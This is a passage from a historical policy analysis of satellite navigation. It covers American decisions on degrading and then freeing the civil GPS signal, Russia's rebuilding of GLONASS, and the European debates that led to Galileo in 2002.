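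On this account, the main reason was that it is hard to sell what someone else gives away. Estimates of the cost of a stand-alone civil system ranged from about $770 million to $2 billion. Pace and colleagues calculated that a company investing $100 million would typically need about $200 million a year in revenue to repay its lenders, pay its taxes and give its investors a normal return. At that ratio, a $1 billion system would need about $2 billion a year from customers who could use GPS for free.

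One company planning a satellite telephone network that depended on GPS for precise time considered building its own time source. It found that this was feasible but would add about a year to the time needed to recover its investment. The company chose GPS and kept its own design in reserve in case American policy changed. Similarly, Russia had paid for an entire global system, but GLONASS receivers were rare outside Russia and the country had earned almost nothing from them.

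The claim therefore held only as long as the United States ran a reliable service and did not charge for it. A firm public promise would make this believable. RAND warned in its summary that an unreliable steward would encourage foreign alternatives. Pace and colleagues thought that even SA might speed up the arrival of competitors that would be hard to deal with.

This was convincing as an account of private investors but weaker as an account of governments, for reasons the authors gave themselves. They wrote that a rival would have to offer something GPS lacked, which could be a political difference such as regional or international control, sought for the sake of national pride or uninterrupted service. They placed space programmes on a spectrum from commercial motives to the desire for autonomy. Towards the autonomy end, security, prestige and science gradually replace commercial reasons.

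A government that wants a system for military advantage does not expect to recover its costs, so a free competitor does not deter it as it does a company. The United States was the best example, having spent more than $10 billion on GPS for military advantage, with no commercial case.

In the study's table of arguments for and against SA, Pace and colleagues listed greater foreign acceptance of GPS as an advantage of switching SA off. But they also noted that foreign users were mainly concerned about Pentagon control, not about whether SA was on. If that was true, the United States could make the signal free, accurate and reliable without removing the main objection.

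They also thought the barriers would fall with time. The technology was relatively simple, and companies were planning networks of communications satellites in low orbits, which might make satellites and launches cheaper. In the meantime, a cautious country could build a supplement to GPS for much less than a replacement. One estimate put the cost of 15 small navigation satellites, launched alongside other payloads, at $85 million.

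### The policy of March 1996

Clinton's directive, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), followed nearly a year of often contentious debate between government departments. It adopted much of RAND's advice, and its seven guidelines show how much the United States was prepared to do.

The first guideline promised a civil service free of direct user fees, but only for "peaceful" uses, which left room to deny the signal to an enemy.

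The second announced an intention to end SA "within a decade", in a way that would give the armed forces time and money to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide every year whether to continue SA, on the advice of the defence secretary and others. This went further than RAND, which had not proposed a date, but it was only a statement of intent and so easier to abandon than a promise.

Under the third guideline, GPS would remain responsive to the National Command Authorities (the president and the defence secretary). None of the other six limited their power to order a change in the signal.

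Under the fourth and fifth guidelines, the United States would cooperate with other governments to balance civil needs against international security, and would "advocate the acceptance of GPS" and its American correction systems as standards for international use. The sixth committed the government to buying commercial GPS products where it could and to not hindering the industry, except for reasons of national security or public safety.

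Clinton's 1996 GPS policy set up a permanent board to manage the system, chaired jointly by the defence and transportation departments. This gave American civil agencies a formal role in managing GPS and foreign governments a right to be consulted. Clinton also told the State Department to explore guidelines with other countries on providing and using GPS, but he did not offer those countries a vote, advance notice of changes, or independent monitoring of the signal.

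Clinton told the Pentagon to find ways to prevent hostile use of GPS and its corrections "without unduly disrupting or degrading civilian uses". This meant replacing the worldwide error in the civil signal with denial of the signal in particular places, and the work became the Navigational Warfare programme. He also told the Pentagon to assess the security implications of alternative satellite navigation systems, so officials already had rivals in mind.

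Congress, like the president, wanted regional denial to replace SA. A provision in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* extract (UNOLS is an American association of oceanographic laboratories) barred the Pentagon from using SA on civil users after 1 May 1996. The ban would lapse if the defence secretary gave Congress a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces by other means.

American manufacturers welcomed the policy. Their trade body, the US GPS Industry Council, told FlightGlobal, "International customers can now make confident investment decisions." The council also urged the government to open talks with Japan, the rest of the Asia-Pacific region and Europe, which suggests it did not think a unilateral statement was enough.

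In Weeden's reading, the campaign to make GPS the world standard appealed to the United States because it could deter rivals and also potentially give the country control over the whole world's access to satellite navigation. He connects this with a belief, common among American security officials after the Soviet collapse, that no other country would match the United States in space or be able to wage this kind of electronic warfare. Because the Pentagon wanted to be able to deny access to the civil signal, it also had less reason to protect the signal against attack.

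The directive fits this reading but does not prove it. It puts promoting GPS as a standard alongside developing ways to deny it, but does not explicitly connect the two. There is also an innocent explanation, since a single standard is good for airlines and American receiver makers, and any military would want to stop enemies from using its own signal. But a foreign defence ministry did not need to know which motive was stronger, because under either one its country would depend on GPS while the United States worked on ways to take it away.

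### The decision of May 2000

The process that ended SA began in December 1998, when Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, asked the staff of the Joint Chiefs to plan for its removal. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies studied the question for 14 months and reported on 17 February 2000 that the Pentagon could set the error to zero. The defence secretary, William Cohen, sent his recommendation to the White House on 26 April, and Clinton approved it two days later.

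On 1 May, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the degradation would end at midnight, Greenwich time, and that civilian users would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), James Baker, who ran the government's ocean and weather agency, gave the accuracy as 100 metres before the change and 10 to 20 metres after it. Every receiver already in use became more accurate at once, without new equipment.

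The change had practical uses. Aviation Today reported that in tests in 1999, cargo pilots coming in to land could not tell from GPS reports whether another aircraft was on the runway or waiting beside it. An error of 10 to 20 metres would make that distinction much easier. That accuracy was still not good enough for precision landings, so the FAA carried on with WAAS. Gene Conti, an assistant secretary of transportation, said at the briefing that some aviation uses needed accuracy of a metre or less.

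A White House fact sheet released at the time, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), attributed GPS's position as the global standard to the American policy of giving away both the signal and the specifications for building receivers. GPS then had more than four million users. This was essentially RAND's earlier argument, but the White House presented the result as already achieved.

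### Why SA ended six years early

The 1996 policy had allowed until 2006 to end the degradation. Aviation Today reported that many observers expected the change in 2003 or 2004 and nobody expected it in May 2000. People on the internet immediately offered explanations. Some thought Clinton wanted to undercut Galileo, the satellite system the Europeans were considering. Others thought he wanted support at the World Radiocommunication Conference, which would open in Istanbul a week later to allocate radio frequencies, or wanted to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign.

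Money gave reporters a simpler reason. He said the government had always meant to end SA once the Pentagon had another way to deny GPS to an enemy, and that the Pentagon had found one sooner than expected. The dates support his account, since the final test took place at about the time of the February report. He refused to describe the method, but said that if the Pentagon blocked the signal in the Balkans, users in Berlin, Frankfurt or Athens would not have a problem.

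The confidential papers broadly support what he said. In a memo released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, and Neal Lane, the science adviser, told Clinton that the Pentagon could block GPS regionally if an unexpected threat emerged. They quoted Cohen's conclusion that SA had "minimal military utility". In a covering note, their staff acknowledged that the decision was "not risk-free", but reported that enemy weapons using GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected.

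Differential correction helps explain why SA had so little value. *Aviation Today* wrote that correction had made SA steadily less relevant to users who needed high precision, such as surveyors. The magazine noted that the internet debate had curiously left out one hypothesis, that the Pentagon's study had simply found SA no longer necessary. But correction had been spreading since before 1995, so it can't explain why the decision came that spring. It reduced what would be lost by giving up SA, and the successful test removed the Pentagon's remaining objection.

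Berger and Lane also wrote to Clinton that a decision now might help to influence the Europeans, who were still weighing whether to go ahead with Galileo. They added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." This aim was in the drafts and remained after heavy editing by the National Security Council staff. A stamp on the final version records that Clinton saw it. Three days later a reporter asked whether pressure from other countries' systems had prompted the decision, and Baker replied that they were "not really a driver".

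Baker may have been sincere, since he spoke for the Commerce Department and had perhaps not seen the secret memo. The memo shows that discouraging Galileo was one of the purposes stated at the highest level for the decision, but not that it was the main one. Berger and Lane mentioned it after the military assessment and the benefits to civil users, and their staff's covering note left it out. Cohen's memo might settle the question, but most of it is still secret.

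Preparations had also been under way since 1998, for an annual report not due until October 2000. Most likely, the successful test determined the year, while Galileo, and perhaps the radio conference, made the White House unwilling to wait until October. Money denied that the conference was a motive, though he thought the change would be welcome there.

The decision was a fairly modest inducement to the Europeans. SA had little military value left, and anyone with a correction service could already remove its effects. Washington also asked for nothing in return. RAND had suggested using the end of SA to win an agreement with Europe and Japan, but according to Money, American diplomats informed the allies of the plan more than they consulted them. Nobody objected. The change gave the allies a better signal but no more say over it.

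### Satellites without the feature

Clinton also kept the means of reversing the decision. In an order dated 28 April, he told Cohen that the Pentagon must do nothing that would prevent it from reactivating SA. Berger and Lane had explained that removing SA from the satellites would be costly, and that the feature might be useful in the unlikely event of a sudden, unforeseen threat. Clinton did not mention this in his public statement. The *Talking Points* assured users that the United States did not intend to use SA on the civil signal again.

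Aviation Today reported that people in the industry understood the Pentagon to have reserved the right to bring back Selective Availability (SA). The makers of WAAS and similar equipment therefore had to keep the complicated software that removed SA errors, and they now had to test and certify it without an SA signal. A foreign transport ministry had a similar problem, because it had an assurance about American intentions but the satellites could still degrade the civil signal.

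In September 2007 the secretary of transportation announced to the ICAO Assembly that the government would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without Selective Availability, the feature that had degraded the civil signal. The government's page *Selective Availability* explains that this would make the decision of 2000 permanent and remove an uncertainty that had worried civil users around the world. Unlike the earlier assurances, this one would be hard for a later president to reverse, because nobody can add such a feature to a satellite already in orbit.

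The decision applied only to the worldwide error. The Pentagon kept its methods of denying the signal regionally, and it was developing a new military signal, M-code, that would let it jam the civil signal in an area without disrupting its own forces. The government had taken seven years to turn its statement of intent into a decision about hardware, and by then the European Union had long since committed itself to Galileo.

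## Russia: GLONASS built, nearly lost and rebuilt

When the United States stopped degrading the civil GPS signal in May 2000, the only other global system, Russia's GLONASS, was running out of satellites. Russia could have let GLONASS lapse and used GPS, which was free and had just become far more accurate. Instead, in August 2001, the Russian government approved a ten-year programme to rebuild GLONASS. That decision is a much better test of whether free access deters rivals than the founding of GLONASS, which predates any American offer of free access.

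### Older than the American offer

The Soviet Union began developing GLONASS in 1976, three years after the GPS programme started, according to Langley's *GLONASS*, a history in the magazine GPS World. Langley leaves open whether Moscow was reacting to GPS or simply wanted the same capability for its own armed forces. The Russian officials Polischuk and Revnivykh write in *Status and development of GLONASS* (2004) that the system's purpose was mainly military. The United States had not yet launched a GPS satellite in 1976, so the Soviet government had no free service to accept or refuse.

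The first launch, on 12 October 1982, carried one test satellite and two dummies of about the same weight, because the engineers planned to save money by launching three satellites at a time. Zak's *Deployment of the GLONASS constellation* dates the second launch to 10 August 1983, three weeks before Soviet forces shot down KAL 007 and five weeks before the White House statement. *The Global Navigation Satellite System GLONASS* (2002), by Russian space officials Polischuk, Kozlov and colleagues, may have encouraged the belief that GLONASS was a reply, because its chronology begins with experimental tests in 1983 and so makes the programme look younger than it was.

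Russia declared GLONASS in limited operation in 1993 and fully operational on 18 January 1996, with 24 satellites. Reaching full operation took more than 70 satellites, by Langley's count, because some launches failed and the satellites did not last long.

### How the constellation shrank

GLONASS was expensive to maintain because its satellites had short lives. Inside GNSS's *GLONASS* gives a design life of three years for the early satellites, against seven and a half for GPS satellites. At that rate Russia needed eight new satellites a year to keep 24 working, while the United States needed about three. Russian satellites eventually lasted about four and a half years, according to Polischuk, Kozlov and colleagues, but Russia still had to replace five or six a year.

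Russia launched no GLONASS satellites between December 1995 and December 1998. Polischuk, Kozlov and colleagues attribute this to a lack of funds. A Penn State course page adds that Kazakhstan's independence caused difficulties over the Baikonur launch site, which had handled every GLONASS launch until then. From 1996 to 2001 Russia put nine satellites into orbit, or one and a half a year. If each lasts four and a half years, that pace can sustain about seven satellites, the number Russia had left in 2001.

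The counts below come from Zak, except those for December 2002 (Polischuk, Kozlov and colleagues) and for December 2011 and October 2017 (Langley).

| Date | Working satellites |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 24 |
| 2001 | 7, then 6 in full service by the end of the year |
| December 2002 | 7, with 3 more in preparation |
| End of 2005 | 14, with 3 more just launched |
| December 2007 | 13, with 3 under servicing |
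| December 2010 | 20 |
| December 2011 | 24 |
| November 2016 | 23 |
| October 2017 | 24 |
| February 2021 | 23 |

Counts around the low point vary a little. *ロシア GLONASS*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives eight usable satellites at the end of 2002. Either figure is far below the 18 that Russian officials considered the minimum for practical use.

### Why Russia paid to rebuild it

On 18 February 1999 a presidential decree ordered the government to maintain and develop GLONASS, and made the civilian space agency a customer for the system alongside the Defence Ministry. But satellites kept failing faster than Russia replaced them. On 20 August 2001 the government approved a 23.6-billion-rouble federal programme for 2002 to 2011. The same month it set aside 600 million roubles to develop a new satellite, GLONASS-M, with a design life of seven years.

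The United States stopped degrading the civil GPS signal in May 2000, after the decree but before the programme. If Russia had wanted GLONASS mainly because GPS was inaccurate, this should have weakened the case for funding it. Instead, the government committed itself more firmly to the system.

Polischuk, Kozlov and colleagues gave the official reasons to an American audience in 2002. They wrote that a country with its own navigation satellites has "vast advantages in international policy and economics". The president had declared GLONASS part of the national patrimony and told the government to maintain it unconditionally. The programme's stated goals were economic development, state security and preserving Russia's leading role in satellite navigation. It was also supposed to produce receivers that could compete abroad. Some of the authors worked for the space agency and others for companies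 that stood to build the equipment, so they had a strong incentive to make the benefits sound large.

Their list of goals mentions neither GPS nor the danger that Washington might deny access to it. StrategyPage's *Space* (2003), a short item on a military news site, reports that the Russian government did not want to depend on a system under the American Defense Department, and that the money was there only because oil prices were high. StrategyPage is a weak source, but its claim about dependence is a natural reading of "state security", and a later official has come closer to saying it. In June 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the state space corporation Roscosmos, named navigation as a field in which Russia has complete sovereignty, according to Interfax's *"Роскосмос" заявил об абсолютном суверенитете РФ в области спутниковой навигации*.

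Oil revenue complicates the test. GLONASS shrank when the state was poor and grew when it was richer, whatever Washington was doing to the civil signal. A better GPS might have slightly weakened support for GLONASS, but the new revenue would have hidden the effect. Russia also already had a satellite factory, a control centre, tracking stations and an allocation of radio frequencies, so rebuilding presumably cost less than building a new system. Its forces had spent decades preparing to fight the country that ran GPS, and few governments had less reason to be satisfied with a free American signal. Russia's choice is therefore weak evidence of what a friendly state would do.

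Free GPS may still have made the neglect of GLONASS easier to tolerate. Langley describes early use of GLONASS as minimal among civilians and soldiers, even inside Russia, so few people lost a service they relied on when the satellites failed. Anyone who needed a position could buy a GPS receiver. Both facts probably reduced the pressure on the government to act sooner.

### Ten years to full coverage

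In December 2001 Yuri Koptev, the head of the space agency, promised to restore the system within three years, but it took ten. By 2004 officials were promising 18 satellites by 2007 and 24 by 2010. Funding grew as the dates slipped. The 2007 federal budget gave GLONASS 11.8 billion roubles, twice the 2006 figure and, without adjusting for inflation, half of what the government had originally planned to spend over the decade.

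In December 2010 a rocket failed to deliver three satellites that should have completed the constellation. Russia regained full global coverage on 8 December 2011, after putting 42 satellites into orbit in nine years. Earlier that year it had launched a GLONASS satellite for the first time from Plesetsk, on its own territory. All GLONASS launches since 2014 have taken place there, so Russia no longer needs the launch site in Kazakhstan to maintain the system.

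Even then, GLONASS was not as good as GPS. StrategyPage's *It's 1996 Again* (2011) reported that the Russian military was fitting much of its equipment with receivers for both GLONASS and the free GPS signal, so that each system could back up the other.

### A free signal that few people used

Russia also offered its civil signal free, and its stated terms were better than the American ones. In March 1995 the government offered GLONASS to ICAO and to the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, "for a long period". Zak dates the formal offer to 1996 and calls it the first attempt to revive the system outside its mainly military role. Polischuk and Revnivykh stress that the civil signal, unlike the GPS signal until 2000, carried no deliberate error. A later Russian paper, *The Federal Russian Mission Oriented Program “GLONASS”*, promises open technical specifications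 and a service "without direct user fees", the phrase used in the American policy.

Hardly anyone took up Russia's offer of free service, probably mainly because of the poor state of its satellites, which the government could not pay to replace. In 2001 worldwide navigation with GLONASS had gaps of up to 14 hours, according to Inside GNSS. No airline could plan around that, and an authority thinking of equipping its aircraft had to ask whether the signal would still exist in ten years. The Japanese Cabinet Office wrote that Russia had barely kept the system going for three or four years, by using satellites beyond their three-year design life.

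GLONASS was also harder to build receivers for. Soviet officials had published little beyond the satellites' orbits and frequencies, and Peter Daly, a professor at the University of Leeds, worked out part of the signal's structure with his students. Russia released the specifications later. GPS satellites share a frequency and receivers tell them apart by their codes, but GLONASS satellites all sent the same code on different frequencies, so manufacturers could not simply reuse a GPS design. They had little reason to develop a new one, because GPS already gave customers their position for free.

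In 2011, the year Russia restored the full constellation, Garmin released handheld receivers that used both GLONASS and GPS, and several phone makers added GLONASS to their devices alongside GPS. Pace and colleagues had argued in 1995 that a reliable free service would keep competitors out of the market. The history of GLONASS supports them as far as users are concerned, since it won almost no users from GPS while its free signal was unreliable. But the lack of users did not stop the Russian state from paying for the system.

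Russia went further with Europe and offered it a share of control. In talks in May, July and October 1998, it proposed jointly developing a new civil system, starting from GLONASS. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) reports that Russia appeared willing to accept joint ownership and management, and had a plan to move GLONASS to civil control. Europe would gain access to Russia's experience in running satellites and to valuable radio frequencies. In the same year the United States told the Commission that it could not consider joint ownership of GPS, mainly for military reasons.

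Russia, whose system was failing, was therefore the one prepared to share control. It had not launched a GLONASS satellite since 1995 and needed a partner who could pay, whereas the United States needed no partner. The Commission saw advantages in Russian involvement but warned that GLONASS needed serious work to build confidence in it, and it recommended a separate European system that Russia might join. The presidential decree of 1999 followed eight days later. It gave the civilian space agency a formal role but left the Defence Ministry in place, so it fell short of the civil control that Russia had discussed with Europe. In 2002 the journalist Karnozov still thought it uncertain whether Russia would rebuild GLONASS alone or with other countries, but Russia eventually rebuilt it itself.

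### GLONASS in 2025 and 2026

Bakanov said in June 2026 that GLONASS was fully deployed, without giving the number of working satellites. The launch record suggests that Russia has been relying on old ones. At the end of 2019 the head of the company that makes the satellites said the plan was to build 27 by 2025. From 2020 to 2025 Russia launched eight. At that pace each satellite would have to last 18 years to keep 24 in service, but they are designed to last seven or ten. Some last far longer, including one that was launched in December 2009 and stayed in service until January 2025.

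Launches became more frequent in 2026. One on 24 August ended a gap of almost a year (Podvig 2026, *Launch of a Glonass-K navigation satellite from Plesetsk*). Another followed in September, and a third, on 7 November, probably also carried a GLONASS satellite (Podvig 2026, *Glonass satellite in orbit*).

GLONASS has remained less accurate than GPS. Langley estimated in 2017 that errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks could make GLONASS positions about half as accurate as GPS ones. One cause was that Russia tracked its satellites mainly from former Soviet territory. It has since looked for sites outside that area, and in October 2026 Bakanov announced plans for more ground stations in South Africa and other African countries, according to RIA Novosti's *Баканов рассказал о планах расширить сеть наземных станций ГЛОНАСС в Африке* (2026).

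A month earlier he had said that accuracy would improve from 8 metres to 2.8 metres in 2027, according to Interfax's *"Роскосмос" анонсировал повышение точности системы ГЛОНАСС в 2027 г. до 2,8 м* (2026). In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, had put accuracy at 2.5 metres and promised 1.3. Unless the system has become much worse since, the two men were using different measures, so neither promise is easy to check.

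Russia's satellites have also depended on foreign electronics. Langley reported that sanctions on radiation-resistant components had apparently delayed the move to a more advanced model, GLONASS-K2. In February 2021 Rogozin promised President Putin that he would replace all foreign parts in GLONASS satellites by 2025. In May 2026 Roscosmos still described complete independence from foreign components as a top priority for Russian spacecraft, according to Lenta.ru's *«Роскосмос» назвал приоритет при создании спутников* (2026).

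In September 2026 Gennady Yerokhin, a senior designer at the state institute TsNIIMash, said that switching to Russian parts had reduced how much data a satellite could carry. Topwar's *ЦНИИмаш* (2026) took this as a warning about GLONASS, but Yerokhin was speaking at a conference on satellite communications, and a navigation signal carries very little data. The more serious risk for GLONASS is that Russian parts wear out sooner, because the system now depends on satellites working past their design lives.

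## 1994 to 2002: Europe asks for shared control and decides to build Galileo

In March 2002 the European Union approved the development of its own global system, Galileo, although Western Europe had far more reason than Russia to be satisfied with GPS. Most Western European governments were American allies, and from 1993 the armed forces of NATO members could use the encrypted military signal. Their civilians used the civil signal for free. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked Washington for a share in the control of GPS before publishing its reasons for Galileo in 1999.

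### Aerosat and NAVSAT

Europe wanted a share in a navigation system before GPS existed. Gleason's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Galileo: Power, Pride, and Profit*, traces this wish back to Aerosat, a plan for satellites to help manage air traffic. American and European officials first discussed it in 1968. By 1971 the Europeans had secured their funding and made it clear that they would not merely subscribe to a service the United States had set up alone. If they could not be equal partners, they would build the system without the Americans.

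In August 1971 the European space research organisation and the US Federal Aviation Administration signed an agreement on Aerosat, a system of four jointly owned satellites. A council would run it, with one vote for the United States and one for Europe, which was more control than Washington offered Europe in the 1990s. The White House never approved the agreement. A second one followed in 1974, after the Pentagon had begun developing GPS. Airlines doubted that Aerosat was worth the money and lobbied against it. Congress ended the American part in 1977, and Europe gave up the project the following year.

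The European Space Agency (ESA) returned to the idea in 1982 with studies for NAVSAT, a civil counterpart to GPS with 24 satellites. Unlike GPS, it would have warned users within moments if a signal went wrong. In 1988 a European airline executive gave another reason for wanting a civil system. He worried that the American military might restrict access to GPS in a crisis or one day decide it no longer needed the system, as the US Navy was already planning to abandon Transit.

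### EGNOS, an improvement that still needed GPS

These plans remained proposals until GPS was complete. In June 1994, three months after the launch that completed the constellation, Europe's transport ministers asked the Commission, ESA and the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol to work together on satellite navigation. That December, the EU's member states endorsed a two-step plan for Europe to build an add-on to the existing systems and then contribute to a new global system under civil control.

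The add-on was EGNOS, the European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service, a counterpart to the American WAAS. EGNOS corrected GPS and GLONASS signals and warned users of faults. Receivers could also measure their distance from its satellites, but in 1996 ESA leased transponders on only two, too few to fix a position without GPS or GLONASS.

European governments accepted this kind of network, which Pace and colleagues had recommended for allies, and until 1999 they put most of their money into it. According to the European Commission, about €52 million of the €58 million that the EU committed to satellite navigation between 1995 and 1998 went to the network. But European governments still wanted an independent system, and according to *The Politics of Galileo* (Lembke, 2001), one purpose of the add-on network was to give European industry the experience to build one.

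Lembke reports that Sweden stayed out of EGNOS because geostationary satellites give poor coverage in the far north. The Association of European Airlines feared that its members would have to pay for EGNOS and then for Galileo.

### What Europe asked for

In January 1998 the Commission presented three options for the second step. Europe could join all the major players in one global system, develop a system with one or more partners, such as the United States or Russia, or build its own. The Commission thought joint development would in principle be the most cost-effective, but only if Europe had firm guarantees against disruption, a full part in design, operation and control, and a chance for its industry to compete in every part of the market. In March the member states endorsed this approach and asked the Commission to sound out the United States and Russia.

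The European Commission repeated the options in its *Galileo* communication of 10 February 1999 and listed three problems it saw in relying on other countries' systems.

The most serious concern was sovereignty and security. Airliners and ships would depend on signals that Europe did not control, and the Commission thought this also mattered for the EU's new common foreign and security policy. It expected Europe to rely on satellite navigation whatever happened, so the open question was how much control Europe would have.

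The Commission also feared that if GPS had a near-monopoly, Europe would find it hard to resist a future fee and might be unable to develop an alternative quickly. This was its weakest argument, since American law had recently ruled out direct fees. But Congress could change that law without Europe's consent, and the Commission described Galileo as a kind of insurance whose value was hard to quantify.

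Finally, European companies might lose out in a market that the Commission thought could be worth €40 billion worldwide by 2005. A company that learned about signal changes later than its American rivals would be at a disadvantage in selling receivers and services.

The Commission also complained about the service itself. GPS worked poorly in cities and at high latitudes, sometimes had unpredictable gaps even over continental Europe, and came with no guarantee that a regulator could rely on to certify a safety system. A better American service could have met some of these complaints, but the Commission wrote in an annex that some of Galileo's main benefits were "political rather than economic". Its first example was keeping control of services on which safety depended.

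Europe accepted the principle of denying access to a satellite signal. The Commission wanted to be able to deny Galileo to enemy forces in wartime, and its experts proposed a second, controlled signal that only authorised subscribers could use during a serious crisis. Like the Americans, they planned a free signal for everyone and a better one for a chosen group, but they wanted Europeans to choose that group.

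### What Washington offered

American and European officials met in May, July and November 1998. According to the European Commission, it soon became clear that the United States, mainly for military reasons, could not consider joint ownership of the GPS satellites or a full European role in controlling them. The United States was willing to discuss other matters if Europe committed to GPS as the global standard.

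| Europe's condition | What Washington would consider in return for that commitment |
|---|---|
| Firm guarantees against disruption | A statement of intent to keep the signal free of direct charges, end Selective Availability, and give an agreed period of notice before any planned withdrawal |
| A full part in design and operation | European participation in modernising GPS, and an "appropriate" role in running its civil side |
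| A full role in control | No joint control of the satellites |
| Open competition for European industry | Nothing specific that the Commission reported |

Much of this only repeated Clinton's 1996 policy and the earlier promises to ICAO. The new element was a European role on the civil side, and the Commission gave the example of European representatives at the American centres that handled civil GPS services. This would have given Europe more information and perhaps some influence, but no power to stop an American decision.

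The offer also did little about the danger that worried Europe most, that the signal could be jammed or degraded during a war. The notice period applied to a planned withdrawal, and a government at war would not announce such interference years ahead.

This account comes from the Commission, which wanted approval for an expensive project and so had some reason to make the American position look rigid. But the refusal fits the 1996 policy and the advice of Pace and colleagues. The Commission also reported that the talks were useful. Both sides agreed that two independent systems would be more robust than one, and the United States accepted that Europe might build its own satellites, provided they worked with GPS and kept to its civil signal structure.

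### The "zero option"

The Commission considered a "zero option", under which Europe would own no navigation satellites and rely on GPS, perhaps with GLONASS. Europe could then spend its research money on EGNOS and on products that used the American signal. The Commission acknowledged that Washington would welcome this choice, but rejected it because Europe would have no adequate assurance that its political, economic and security interests were safe.

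It also warned that Europe would soon lose the choice. The United States had settled the basic design of its next satellites, and once they were in orbit the market would have adopted GPS as its standard. Europe would then find it very hard, probably impossible, to enter. The Commission was trying to hurry governments into a decision, so it may have exaggerated. But if it was even partly right, the free signal was deterring rivals after all, because each new user made a rival system harder to establish.

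A comparison of two designs suggests that doing without GPS would cost Europe roughly €600 million more, an increase of over a third. The first, with 21 satellites in medium orbits and three in geostationary orbits, would cost about €1.6 billion and come close to European requirements, but it would need GPS and local corrections to meet them fully. The second, with 36 satellites in medium orbits and nine in geostationary orbits, would meet them by itself for about €2.2 billion. The controlled signal and certification work would add €600 million to €750 million to either design.

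Free GPS did affect how Europe could pay for Galileo. The European Commission wrote that it would be "illusory" to expect private companies to build the system alone while the United States gave its basic signal away. Pace and colleagues had predicted the same for commercial rivals. The Commission responded by seeking public money and trying to attract private investors with paid extra services. It also planned to keep Galileo's basic signal free for as long as the GPS one was, so American policy limited what a European operator could charge even before it had any satellites.

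### Three years of argument

On 25 January 1999, two weeks before the Commission published its proposal, Vice President Al Gore announced that future GPS satellites would carry two more civil signals, one of them for uses on which lives depend. Gleason notes that this weakened the commercial case for Galileo, because the Commission had hoped to charge for that kind of service.

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. American forces dominated the campaign, partly because of their satellite-guided weapons, and Europeans saw how far behind they were. That August a French research ministry official, Arnaud Salomon, cited Kosovo in arguing that Europe must not stay "under the yoke of an American monopoly" (quoted in Lembke).

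The EU's transport ministers endorsed the Commission's plan on 17 June, a week after the bombing stopped. But they approved only a study phase, for which the EU and ESA each provided about €40 million, and they expected private investors to do most of the building and financing.

The United States stopped degrading the civil signal in May 2000. This gave Europe one of the things Washington had offered in 1998, without requiring it to adopt GPS as the standard. The political scientist Kazuto Suzuki, whose work Gleason discusses, thinks one original purpose of Galileo was to press the Americans to make this change. If so, the pressure may have helped a little, because Clinton's advisers did have Galileo in mind when they recommended it. In Suzuki's view, the change then gave European governments a "big headache", because a major reason for the programme had gone but it had gained its own momentum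 in the EU and ESA.

In December 2000 Galileo seemed to be in trouble. The Commission wanted a firm commitment to the system, which it now expected to cost €3.25 billion by 2008, and the transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, threatened to withdraw her support if ministers did not commit public money in time. They postponed the decision anyway. Lembke, who interviewed European officials at the time, attributes the delay to doubts about funding and revenue, the definition of Galileo's security services, and the legal structure for managing it.

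All the governments agreed on civilian control, but they disagreed about what Galileo was for. France, Italy and Spain saw it as a public service with a strategic purpose, and smaller countries such as Finland, Norway and Switzerland also stressed its political importance. France argued that Europe should not let detailed cost analyses delay the project. French officials also wanted Galileo's security role to include military security.

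Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden hesitated. They saw Galileo mainly as a commercial venture and wanted private companies to commit early, as proof that customers would pay. These governments opposed military use because they thought it would frighten off investors, though Lembke adds that their armed forces did not necessarily agree. The companies wanted governments to pay until Galileo had at least caught up with GPS.

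Lembke does not list the improvement in GPS among the reasons for the delay, and in his account none of the reluctant governments argues that the American signal had become good enough. The improvement probably mattered indirectly. Investors had to ask who would pay for a European signal when the free one had just improved, and the reluctant governments cared most about what investors thought.

The two sides moved closer in the spring of 2001, when France, Italy and Spain accepted a strictly civil system under private control and Germany eased its demand for early private money. The Netherlands still wanted clearer terms. According to Gleason, the transport ministers approved the development phase in March 2002, despite serious American objections, only after pressure from Europe's heads of government and from military leaders, who stressed Galileo's strategic importance.

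Galileo faltered after the GPS signal improved in May 2000, as it should have if Europe had mainly wanted a better signal. But the arguments were about money and management, and the governments went ahead 22 months after the improvement. Accuracy had been the easiest complaint to answer, and GPS errors were now 10 to 20 metres, against the less than 10 that the Commission had wanted. Washington had not supplied a guarantee, an immediate warning of faults, or a vote, so Europe still had reasons to seek both a better service and shared control. The pressure that ended the delay came from people concerned with strategy, which suggests that control was the stronger reason.

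### Power, economic gain or pride

Gleason tried to weigh the motives by comparing three explanations from the study of international relations. In the "realist" explanation, states seek power and military security. The "liberal" one stresses cooperation, efficiency and economic gain, and the "ideational" one stresses identity, pride and prestige. For each decision he looked at who ran the programme, who paid for it, whose requirements came first and how leaders justified it in public. He also interviewed people in industry and officials from the Commission, ESA, the French space agency and the French military.

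He concluded that liberal motives mattered most in 1999. Transport and research ministers made the decisions, the money came from civil budgets, and he found no defence body with a veto over the design. European armed forces had shown little interest in Galileo, perhaps because many could already use the encrypted GPS signal. Prestige mattered less than it had in earlier European space projects.

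He judged that by the 2002 decision power had become the most important motive and that pride counted least, though he found this decision harder to interpret. Civil officials still ran Galileo with civil budgets, but between the two decisions the EU had begun to build a defence policy and a rapid reaction force. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and Europe's discomfort with the Bush administration's readiness to act alone also made an independent system more attractive.

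Gleason's evidence for 1999 is not decisive, because the Commission had no authority over defence and ESA could work only for peaceful purposes. The organisers and their budgets would therefore have been civil whatever the governments privately wanted. Gleason raises the possibility that leaders presented Galileo as purely civil because they could not have agreed on it otherwise. He also calls his weightings subjective, and he could not use documents in French, German or Italian, which is a serious limitation because France was Galileo's strongest supporter.

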